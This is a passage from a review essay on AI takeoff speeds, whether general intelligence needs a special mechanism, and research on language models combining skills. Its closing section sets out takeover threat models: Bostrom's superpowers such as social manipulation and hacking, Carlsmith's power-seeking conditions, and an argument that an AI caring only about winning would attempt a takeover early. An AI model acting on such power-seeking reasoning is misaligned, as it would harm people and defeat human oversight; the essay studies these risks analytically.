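The first explanation has some mathematics behind it. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The average number of attempts before it is lost, counting the failed one, is

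1 / (1 − p)

This gives 10 when p is 90%, 20 when p is 95%, and 100 when p is 99%. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had favoured culture all along. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Fishing might spread long before house-building does, so the number of surviving skills could still grow smoothly.

Ngo also doubted that people will always find the simple improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Computing power kept growing in the meantime, and an idea that arrives late may produce a larger jump because more hardware is available to run it. Training methods, rather than people, also determine most of the details of a modern AI, so developers could miss an improvement they would have noticed in an engine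 or a bridge.

Ngo gave a 50% chance that some simple changes would have made other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. If Christiano's argument needs both and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. But the second condition is stricter than necessary, because progress could still be fairly smooth if developers missed some improvements, as long as they rarely missed a huge one for long. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

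*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related objection to Christiano. Evolution takes small steps, so if ability rose steeply along its path, there must be places where small steps have large effects. AI developers might come across such places too, especially since they usually optimise test scores and other stand-ins for intelligence. This is reasonable but weak evidence, as the essay says. The "steep" rise took hundreds of thousands of years, and a process can be quick for evolution without involving any jumps.

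*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human evolution is a poor guide to AI training because the two differ in what each learner inherits. Before people could pass knowledge to their children, each brain learned from scratch and its learning was lost at death, while evolution made only one small adjustment to the genes per generation. Once people could pass knowledge on, progress no longer had to wait for genes, and it sped up enormously. AI training keeps what a model has learned after each small adjustment, and language models start from a large part of the written culture that humans took millennia to produce.

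AI therefore already has much of the advantage that separated us from chimpanzees. A similar gain may still be ahead, because present models mostly do not retain what they learn on the job. If a million copies could learn from their work and share the results, they might accumulate knowledge much faster than human culture does. That would be a large change, but developers know that continual learning is missing and are working on it, whereas evolution was not directed at producing culture.

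### What language models did to the debate

Both sides can cite language models as evidence. The basic recipe for these models is simple. Developers train a large network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it further to be useful. They did not have to design separate systems for law, chemistry and poetry. The same kind of network also handles images and speech.

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than he had argued. He had been surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how well such systems improve with more computing power. Because AI was improving quickly without improving itself, he also found it more plausible than he had before that AI would spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence.

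The first argument for the opposite reading concerns computing power. In the original debate, Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson attributed most progress to hardware and the vigorous use of old methods. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition fits his account, because the winning team used graphics processors to train a much larger version of an existing kind of network.

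Hanson also expected AI designs to become standardised, so that improvements would spread between teams, while Yudkowsky expected AI projects to stay so different that they could share little. Designs have since converged as Hanson expected. Most leading systems now use transformers, and a better transformer can help with language, images and speech. Language models also depend on an enormous amount of human content, which is close to what Hanson meant when he said that minds need a large base.

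AlphaGo Zero offers better support for Yudkowsky on this last point. It surpassed centuries of accumulated expertise without learning from any human games, which he took as evidence that human content is dispensable. Hanson replied that Go is narrow, like an ordinary software product, while an economy's mental work is as varied as a nation's activities. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, started by learning from human games. So human content seems easier to do without when a game has simple rules and a computer can play it against itself millions of times.

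People also disagree about whether language models came from big insights or small ones. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways. Others credit the transformer, more computing power and perhaps one or two further ideas. Both can be true, because a simple idea can need a lot of engineering before it works at scale.

The learning procedure behind language models is fairly compact, but the finished models look more like ensembles. Bair's team found attention heads that matter far more for mathematics than for general tests, and Zhou's team found different groups of neurons for different kinds of text. A language model is close to the commenter's toolmaker, except that most of the toolmaking happens in training. The toolmaker matters more for takeoff than the tools do, because a change that makes training twice as efficient could improve the next model at almost everything,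 even if none of the model's skills helps any other.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

Transfer experiments test more directly whether abilities improve together. In people, the results are mostly discouraging. In a 2010 study, Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 volunteers practise computerised brain-training exercises for six weeks. The volunteers got better at the exercises, but there was no evidence that they got better at other tasks, even closely related ones.

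Language models show some transfer between skills. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with and without computer code in their initial data. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in world knowledge. Programming performance improved far more, about twelvefold.

How well training in one subject transfers to others depends on the training method as well as the subject, so mathematics has no single rate of transfer. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, further on mathematics alone in two ways. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost general abilities. When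 it learned by reinforcement, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, the gains transferred well to other domains.

In a 2025 study using 92,000 problems from six domains, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found that models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other domains. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or reasoning about tables, the models needed training in that domain. Initial training includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, and less of the other three. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the models to make better use of skills they already had, which would look like transfer without creating a new general ability.

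These results don't fully fit either hypothesis, and they come from models much smaller than the leading ones. But even weak transfer can add up. Suppose an advance improves its own domain by 1 point and each of 99 others by 0.05 points. The gains in the other domains total 4.95 points, but a researcher who tested only two or three of them might dismiss the effect as negligible.

Transfer between existing skills is also weak evidence about how fast a system could learn a new one. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how many examples or hours a model needs in an unfamiliar domain before and after training in other domains.

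### A missing core, a threshold, or no generality at all

Byrnes believes that the brain has a simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and he can accept most of this evidence. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that language models get their abilities by imitating people, whereas people invented language, farming and science with nobody to imitate. If so, experiments on language models reveal little about the core, but this also makes the core hard to test for until somebody builds it. It would count against his view if systems descended from language models kept mastering open-ended work, such as founding new fields of research, with no change of method.

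Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough memory and time. A machine either has this property or lacks it, and a very simple machine can have it. Ruthenis thinks humans have a comparable ability to model almost anything, from atoms to markets, and use the model to plan. In his view, an AI that gained this ability would work differently from every earlier system, though it might need time to make full use of it.

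Ruthenis thought that language models had not crossed the threshold. A model told that a made-up word equals −1 can use the word in a calculation, but perhaps only by putting it into a ready-made routine for variables. On this view, the model learned its routines in training and can't build new ones. This is hard to check from outside, because a game that looks new may resemble several that the model already knows. Ruthenis took the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence, but that evidence no longer holds because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A defender could answer that the solutions recombine known routines, but then recombination can do much of what the threshold was supposed to explain.

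The comparison to computers also has problems. Ordinary computers passed the Turing threshold decades ago, yet programs that can in principle plan with any model have not been especially good at planning. As with random search, a universal method is not enough if it is inefficient.

Another critic showed how a smooth change could look like a threshold. Imagine that each useful idea leads on average to r further ideas. Starting from a ideas, the eventual total is

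total = a / (1 − r)

for any r below 1. When r is 0.5, the total is 2a. It is 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A system that improved steadily would seem to take off near the end, although nobody had added a new mechanism.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the premise that humans are general. They argue that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who can't beat a computer program that is not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny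 fraction of possible problems.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which every method of learning or searching does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. No single method can therefore be best for all of them. But the compact hypothesis is only about real problems, which have a great deal of structure in common, while most possible problems have no pattern at all. How much structure real problems share is an empirical question outside the theorem's scope.

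Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do useful things we can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They favour giving it the common knowledge it starts from through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. So although they argue for specialised skills and deny that human intelligence is general, they would still rely on a broadly applicable way of learning to produce the specialists.

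## Whether combining modules needs a mechanism of its own

If general ability comes from many narrow procedures, something has to choose among them and combine their results. Whatever does this might be another ordinary procedure, or it might itself be the special mechanism in question. The argument that it is ordinary is decades old, but experiments on language models can now test some of the argument's premises.

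### The decomposition argument

Minsky gave the argument its classic form in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as made of simple parts that he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. To add a block, further agents find one, grasp it and put it on top. The lowest agents only move a hand or an eye, so no agent has to understand towers.

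Applied to transformative AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every capability that transformative AI needs splits into narrower ones.
2. Researchers can build each of the narrower ones with known methods.
3. Dividing up tasks, picking modules and joining results are capabilities too, so researchers can split and build them in the same way.
4. Therefore transformative AI needs no special mechanism.

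The claim about splitting is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A split only helps if every piece is easier than the whole. Somebody could split "prove this theorem" into "think of a proof" and "write it down", and all the difficulty would still lie in thinking of the proof. Research also splits into steps such as choosing a question, finding data and writing code, but Fujimura's agent still had trouble choosing questions that mattered.

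The claim about building has a different problem, because known methods now include training a large language model on much of what people have written. If every narrow module is such a model with a little extra training for its job, researchers can build all the modules, but they are still relying on a general ingredient, since every module contains one.

### How simple a coordinator can be

If a coordinator has parts, something must coordinate them, and if that coordinator also has parts, something else must coordinate those, apparently without end. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this regress is harmless as long as each level is less intelligent than the one above. An intelligent coordinator can be a committee of less intelligent ones, each of which is a committee of still less intelligent ones. After enough levels, the members only have to answer yes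 or no, and a switch can replace each of them.

Sorting a shuffled pack of cards shows how this can work. A person keeps halving the pack until every pile is a single card, then merges the piles two at a time, always taking the lower of the two top cards. With 1,024 cards, this takes ten rounds of merging. The only skill needed is comparing two cards, which is far simpler than sorting a pack.

Dennett's reply shows that the regress can end, but not that it ends for every capability. Merging sorted piles is easy because nothing in one pile can change the order of another. Writing an essay is different. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, pointed out that while writing he had to keep an overall impression of his subject in mind most of the time, and that this impression changed as he wrote. Joining sections by separate writers into an equally good essay would require understanding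 the subject about as well as a single author would.

How much ability is saved by splitting a task depends heavily on how much it takes to coordinate the parts. If coordinating a task takes half as much ability as doing the whole task, then after ten levels of splitting, the coordinators need only about a thousandth of the original ability. If coordinating takes 99% as much, they still need about 90%.

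### Parts on paper and parts in practice

Even if we had a complete list of simple parts, we might not know how to arrange them. An engineer can build all of a computer's logic from one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers had switches that could do this job before the Second World War, but John von Neumann did not describe the design that most later computers follow, with the program and the data in the same memory, until 1945. Somebody could have said correctly in 1940 that computers need no special component, and still not have known this design.

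Breaking a special mechanism down into ordinary parts can therefore explain how it works without showing that it doesn't exist. On a strict reading, a coordinator made entirely of ordinary skills isn't a special mechanism, but the label matters little to a forecaster, because if nobody knows the right arrangement of those skills, finding it could improve AI as abruptly as adding a new ingredient would. Minsky himself wrote that simple agents produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways".

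Some parts may also be impossible to build separately. In *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), Thórisson and Nivel argued this about "transversal functions", which affect nearly everything a mind does. They named directing attention, learning and keeping track of time. Their example was a household robot that washes dishes, cooks and plays with the cat. If a child pushes a screwdriver into an electrical socket, the robot has to notice, recognize the danger and stop what it is doing. An engineer building only a dishwashing module would have no reason to make it watch for children. To join ready-made skills into such a robot, they thought, engineers would need "superglue software" that could switch smoothly between tasks, learn new combinations of skills and guess what unfamiliar things mean. They concluded that designers must include transversal functions from the outset.

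They also predicted that hand-assembled modules would soon become too complicated to integrate, and this has held up fairly well. The systems that now move easily between cooking advice, law and programming are mostly single networks that learned these subjects together, and their designers put a form of attention in almost every layer instead of in a separate module. Learning has been harder to spread through the system. Developers have mostly given finished models notes and databases to consult, and continual learning is still the most persistent gap on lists of missing capabilities. Thórisson and Nivel would have expected this difficulty when such a function is added afterwards, though it doesn't prove that adding it is impossible.

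### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) turned the decomposition argument into a forecast that AI would develop as a growing collection of services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, with limited time and resources. Eventually the collection would cover every task, including creating new services. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services and argued that it would amount to general intelligence, even if no single system in it was a general agent.

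Drexler's main evidence was the division of labour. Organisations can do things no individual can because their members separately learn chemistry, finance and engineering, which have little to do with one another. He also thought that narrow parts could make a broad system more reliable. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds.

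Drexler treated coordination as one more service and suggested a way to do part of it. Deep-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors (lists of numbers), with similar things getting similar vectors. A system could represent tasks and services in the same way and send each task to the services whose vectors are closest to its own.

Suppose the three numbers in a vector stand for language, vision and planning. A request to describe a photograph in French might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). A translator is (1, 0, 0), an image recogniser is (0, 1, 0) and a route planner is (0, 0, 1). To measure how well each service fits, the system multiplies each number in the request by the corresponding number for the service and adds the results. The image recogniser scores 0.8, the translator 0.6 and the route planner 0, so the system would call the first two. Drexler cited a method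 for such searches that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

However, these scores don't show that the system must recognise the picture before translating. This kind of matching solves the problem of choosing services, but not the separate and harder problem of arranging them.

Matching also answers only part of Fodor's objection that almost anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to a belief. Vectors learned from existing text put two subjects close together if people have already connected them. If nobody has noticed that a fact in botany bears on a problem in astronomy, the two will probably be far apart. A language model can instead compare every word in its input with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 such pairs and a text of a million words has about 500 billion, so this takes a lot of computation for long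 texts and is infeasible for everything ever written. Language models still judge everyday relevance much better than one would expect from Fodor's argument, although connections that nobody has made before are a harder test.

Drexler proposed layers of fallback for tasks that no existing service fits. A system that specialises in quick training would try to make a new service, and if it couldn't, a slower system that uses more resources would carry out full AI research. This answers the objection that a fixed set of modules can't deal with new kinds of task, but the original question then applies to the system that makes new services. A service that can create a service for any task is very close to what other writers mean by general intelligence. Drexler accepted this, and said his view differed from the usual one mainly in its terminology, its concreteness and its rejection of a single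 unified agent.

The services also may not be narrow in the way the decomposition argument requires, because a service with a narrow job might still need very general intelligence to do it. Drexler thought a superhuman translator, for example, would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering.

### What the critics predicted, and what happened

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first but did not expect them to stay ahead. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he drew on deep learning to argue that when developers can train one system on a whole task, it works better than a system of hand-designed stages. This had already happened in image recognition and language processing. Shah later said that structured systems arrive early and integrated ones gradually replace them once there is enough computing power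 and data.

Drexler answered that integrated systems only look simpler because people can't see inside them. A system that does chemistry and finance needs the knowledge for both, whether it is built as one module or two. This is a fair point about complexity, but Shah's claim was about performance, and the evidence since 2019 mostly supports it. General language models now do translation, summarising and programming, which used to need separate systems. The AI Scientist needed elaborate control software, while Fujimura's later agent worked with written instructions. In a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about complexity.

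A commenter on Shah's summary questioned whether researchers can build every narrow part, giving the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and a narrow predictor would easily miss whatever is new about the next one. A general reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the other services. Shah replied that he did not really know how to build such a service, and that Drexler's case rested more on the general trend of AI progress than on detailed designs.

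Ngo argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so unifying services that need similar faculties would be more efficient. Suppose 100 services each need 100 units of training, 90 of which teach things they all need, such as understanding language. Training them separately takes 10,000 units. Teaching the common part once and then specialising each service takes 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090 units, about a ninth as much. The industry now works roughly this way. A few companies train very large general models, which they and others adapt to particular jobs.

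Ngo also expected that combining modules for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, so the overseer would itself be a powerful general system. So far this looks right, since the coordinator in a team of agents is usually a general language model. His prediction about how such a system would learn was less accurate. He thought the most likely route to a strongly superhuman system was an agent with open-ended goals, perhaps trained by acting in simulated worlds. Language models instead got most of their knowledge from text, and developers trained them to act as agents afterwards.

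The blogger Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic to Drexler, but noted that modularity seemed less important in machine learning than in ordinary software. As a test, he proposed counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car. More than ten would suggest that Drexler was broadly right, and fewer than ten that he was wrong about modularity. The evidence since then is mixed but has moved against Drexler. In 2024 Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a network trained to turn camera images into driving decisions, while Waymo kept its driving system more divided into separate parts.

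Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, distinguishing the lumpiness of innovation, his own subject, from the lumpiness of tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would be much less efficient. Hanson compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected each industry to end up with one giant firm. Most industries did not, and economists have studied why under the heading "make versus buy". A firm usually does better to buy something than to make it, unless the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson expected AI systems of much larger scope to need much more internal structure, as large software and large firms do.

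The comparison is useful, but it gives the critics more support than Hanson thought. Understanding a question is hard to specify in a contract because almost every other step depends on it, and general models do that work internally. They tend to use outside tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker, only for tasks that are easy to specify. Firms are also an awkward example for the decomposition argument. Every employee of a chemical company already has general intelligence, so the division of labour shows what general minds can do together, not that narrow parts would be enough.

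Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Drexler in January 2026 for foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*). Drexler predicted this well, since most people use AI for bounded jobs and many copies of a model work at once on unrelated tasks. He was less accurate about how developers would make the services, which is the part that bears on whether general ability can come from narrow pieces.

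### Whether models can learn to combine skills

If joining is an ordinary capability, a model that has the component skills should be able to learn to combine them by ordinary training. It doesn't have to be able to combine them without that training, and the experiments suggest that it usually can't.

*OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but left out every problem that needed both skills at once. The models often scored above 69% on each skill. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on each of two independent steps should solve about 49% of the combined problems if joining the steps adds no difficulty. But in almost all cases, models that had mastered both skills failed to generalise to problems that required them together. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills that the models had practised enough together.

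Showing a model examples doesn't reliably help either. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks along with examples of a task that combined them, and the simple examples sometimes made performance worse. The models had trouble recognising that the task was a combination and matching each skill to the right step. The ability to combine skills matters because nobody can practise every combination. With 20 skills and tasks of five steps, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences.

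Several experiments show that training can improve a model's ability to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews some of them. In the Skill-Mix test, a model must write a short text on a random topic, such as gardening, using several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor and a misleading clue. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills that had not appeared in this training. The second result matters more here because it suggests that the models had learned something about combining skills in general.

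Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in 2025. They invented functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model what each one does. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, as well as longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different kind of puzzle, as long as the model already had the basic skills for that puzzle. Training the model to imitate worked examples of the same problems had none of these effects.

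*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a similar method for ordinary mathematics. The researchers joined problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They trained some models on two-part problems and others only on the original problems, then tested both groups on three-part problems.

| Size of model (billions of weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on two-part problems |
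|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

The smallest model's gain from 40% to 69% could also have come from becoming more reliable at each step, rather than better at joining the steps. If the three parts are equally hard and independent, those overall scores correspond to success rates of about 74% and 89% on each part. But the models in the comparison group also had reinforcement learning on single problems, so practice at separate steps is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

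Even when the parts are the same, some ways of combining them remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, the player can reach 26 as (2 × 3) + (4 × 5), which splits the calculation evenly. The player can reach 25 as ((2 + 3) × 4) + 5 or as 5 + (4 × (3 + 2)), which are the same calculation, but the second puts the complicated part on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrangements they had not seen. They mastered the evenly split arrangements first and stayed weak on those with the complicated part on the right, possibly because a model writes from left to right and has to commit to the opening number before it has worked out the rest.

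Reinforcement learning might create a coordinator, or it might only train the model to use what it already has. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, examined this with arithmetic that wraps around after 10, so that 7 + 5 gives 1. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that a small language model couldn't rely on the arithmetic it already knew. In half of the problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

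They taught different copies of the model different strategies. The forward strategy works through the operations in order, which suits problems with a known start, and the backward strategy undoes them from the end, which suits problems with an unknown start. A copy that knew only the forward strategy solved nearly all the known-start problems but only 60–65% of the unknown-start ones, or about 80% overall. A copy that knew both strategies also scored about 80%, because it picked between them at random.

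All the copies then went through reinforcement learning on longer problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies that knew both strategies reached at least 95% on both types of problem in all three runs. Most of the improvement came from matching each problem to the right strategy. The models had no separately designed router and no instructions on which strategy to use, so an ordinary reward was enough to produce a simple coordinator.

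However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear during this training; the models only chose between strategies they already had, or got better at them. This seems to conflict with Yuan's finding that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining old ones, but the disagreement may be partly about what counts as new. The initial training of Yuan's model probably included examples of feeding one result into another, since computer code is full of them. Reinforcement learning could then have taught the model to apply this familiar way of combining functions to unfamiliar ones. Testing this would require a model whose initial training contained no nested procedures, which would be hard to arrange with anything resembling ordinary text.

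For short tasks with checkable answers, the premise about joining looks mostly right. Joining is a capability of its own that models often lack, and developers can improve it without a new kind of mechanism. It is less clear how far this extends to long projects. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* separates three difficulties that grow with the size of a task: continuing for more steps than in training, switching between skills, and using results from much earlier in the work. An AI scientist would face all three for months without a quick way to check its answers.

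### Specialists and copies

Teams of AI agents attempt longer work, but they test the decomposition argument only if their members are distinct specialists. If every member is a copy of one general model, the team shows only that a big job can be split among general workers, which human organisations had already shown.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) proposes the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills and tools but are not generally intelligent individually. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might assign the work, another search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the calculations. One reason to expect such groups is that a business gains little by paying for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist will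 do.

If such a group could do nearly everything a person can, while none of its members came close, that would be strong evidence for the decomposition argument, but for now it is a hypothesis. In practice, the four agents in the example might be one language model with four sets of instructions and tools. The group's general ability would then come from the shared model.

Even an impressive result from a team of copies would not test the argument. Suppose dozens of copies of one general model divided up a hard theorem and together wrote a computer-checked proof. Their success would be good evidence that general models can coordinate a very large job, but weak evidence that narrow modules could have done it, because the copies would be much more alike than the chemists and accountants in a firm.

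Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to combine separate pieces of work. A large proof consists of smaller results called lemmas, each with an exact statement. One agent can use another's lemma without reading its proof, because a proof-checking program has already confirmed that the proof is correct. That program is a true specialist, and it does some of the work that a coordinator would otherwise do. Few other projects are so easy to split into parts that can be checked separately. If two agents write separate chapters of a history book, no program can confirm that the chapters fit together, so somebody has to read both.

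In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, too, one general model filled both the Researcher and Coder roles. To test the argument properly, experimenters would need a team of narrow models, none of which could do most of the work alone. They could then change only the coordinator. If a small coordinator did nearly as well as a leading general model, combining the modules would take only modest skill, as Minsky and Dennett supposed. If the team's results rose and fell with the coordinator's general ability, most of the intelligence would be in the coordinator, and dividing the rest of the work among specialists would not explain that intelligence.

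## Which capabilities would be enough for decisive power

An AI might become dangerous long before it could do everything a person can. Some of the abilities listed as part of general intelligence, such as keeping a musical beat, would be little help in taking over a country. Several writers have therefore asked which capabilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would allow complete world domination. They list only a few capabilities, but some of these are very broad.

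### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014):

- **intelligence amplification**, or making AI (including itself) more intelligent
- **strategising**, or planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents
- **social manipulation**, or understanding people and persuading them
- **hacking**, or finding and using flaws in computer systems
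- **technology research**, or designing advanced technologies
- **economic productivity**, or doing intellectual work that earns money

Bostrom argued that a system with one of these capabilities could use it to gain the rest, so if he is right, a single capability could be enough. An AI that was superb at improving AI could give itself the other five. One that was superb only at strategy might arrange to become the system that human researchers chose to improve.

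The bar for that capability is extremely high, though. In Bostrom's sense, a skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined skill of the rest of civilisation, so two rivals can't both have the same one. A program that hacked better than any person would not qualify if the world's security teams, using their own AI, could together outdo it. Bostrom also suspected that building a machine with any one of the six superpowers would be as hard as building general intelligence. Strategising, for example, draws on politics, economics and psychology, among other fields. The list may be short because each entry combines so many abilities.

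Turning one superpower into another also takes time. A system that earned a fortune would still have to spend it on research and wait for results, and governments could freeze its accounts in the meantime. Bostrom's claim is therefore most convincing for intelligence amplification, where the AI works directly on improving its own intelligence.

### Crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the mental abilities needed to take over the world. He argues that an AI with those abilities should worry them just as much, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

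Sotala defines a crucial capability as one that, at a high enough level, could let a system cause a catastrophe even if the system is not superhuman overall. Sotala gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples, and expects there are others, including some that nobody has thought of.

This lets Sotala answer a common objection. The writer Kevin Kelly, for instance, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call a machine simply smarter than humans. Sotala replies that an AI only has to be ahead on the dimensions that matter for the danger in question. That answers the claim that AI is safe because intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't show that the dangerous dimensions are few, or that an AI could be far ahead on them while weak on the rest. Manipulating a government over several months, for example, would take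 language, memory, planning and a good grasp of what other people believe.

The number of capabilities an AI needs also depends on how bad an outcome one has in mind. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a technological or other advantage large enough to threaten a catastrophe, meaning serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. This is a lower bar than world domination. An AI could cause such a catastrophe in a failed takeover, or while trying only to protect itself from other AIs.

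Competition could lead AIs to make such attempts sooner. An AI with no rivals has reason to wait until it is almost sure to win. But suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and expects a stronger rival to cut that to 2% by next year. If it cares only about winning, it will act today, even though it will probably fail. So a forecaster who watches only for AI that could conquer the world may overlook weaker systems that could do enormous harm.

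### Who does the planning

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, defines dangerous AI as any AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, whether or not it is generally intelligent, conscious or able to pass for human in conversation. Turchin describes three forms: an independent agent that outperforms people at most tasks, an AI that greatly speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and a state that has joined AI to its surveillance, planning and military systems. These forms need very different capabilities. The weapons AI might have no goals of its own and only answer a reckless person's questions, while the independent agent would need to act without human help.

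Joseph Carlsmith wrote a 2021 report about AI that seeks power for itself, so its requirements are closer to those of Turchin's independent agent. The systems that concern Carlsmith meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, persuasion, or political and military strategy.
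- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans to reach its objectives and carries them out, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

Neither planning nor knowledge of power would meet all three conditions on its own. A chess program plans but has no knowledge of power outside the game, while a system that could explain coups in detail but never pursued an objective would have that knowledge without planning.

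Carlsmith does not require the system to be better than people at everything. For the three conditions to lead to a catastrophe, people must also deploy such systems, and the systems must seek power in ways nobody intended and succeed on a large scale. Some catastrophes don't require all three conditions, because a person who misuses an AI can do the planning and already understands why power is useful.

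### Minimal sufficient sets

These proposals have a common structure. A set of capabilities is sufficient for an outcome if, in given circumstances, having all of them is enough to bring it about. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one capability would make it insufficient. The same outcome can have several minimal sufficient sets, and these can overlap.

Suppose there are four capabilities, A, B, C and D. An AI system has each of them with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If the outcome requires all four, the chance that the system has what it needs is

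0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Now suppose that A with B and C is enough, and so is A with D. The chance that B and C are not both present is 0.75, and the chance that D is absent is 0.5. Both of these happen with probability 0.375, so at least one of the two ways of completing the set is available with probability 0.625. The system also needs A, which gives

0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, or about 31%.

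The capabilities are as likely as before, but the risk is five times as high because there are now two ways for a system to be dangerous. A system with A and D would be dangerous even without B, so lacking B is not enough to make AI safe.

Both figures depend on the assumption of independence. The table keeps each capability's probability at 0.5 and changes only how they go together.

| How the capabilities are related | All four needed | A with B and C, or A with D |
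|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 31% |
| Each has an 80% chance in a strong generation of models and 20% in a weak one, with the two generations equally likely | 21% | 39% |
| All four always appear together | 50% | 50% |
| B, C and D appear together, independently of A | 25% | 25% |
| B and C appear together, D appears only when they don't, and A is independent | 0% | 50% |

The risk goes up when capabilities that a system needs together tend to arrive together. It can go down when this happens with alternatives, because a system that lacks one probably lacks the other, so the figure in the last column falls from 31% to 25% when B, C and D always appear together. If developers specialise, half of all systems may have enough capabilities for decisive power even though none has all four.

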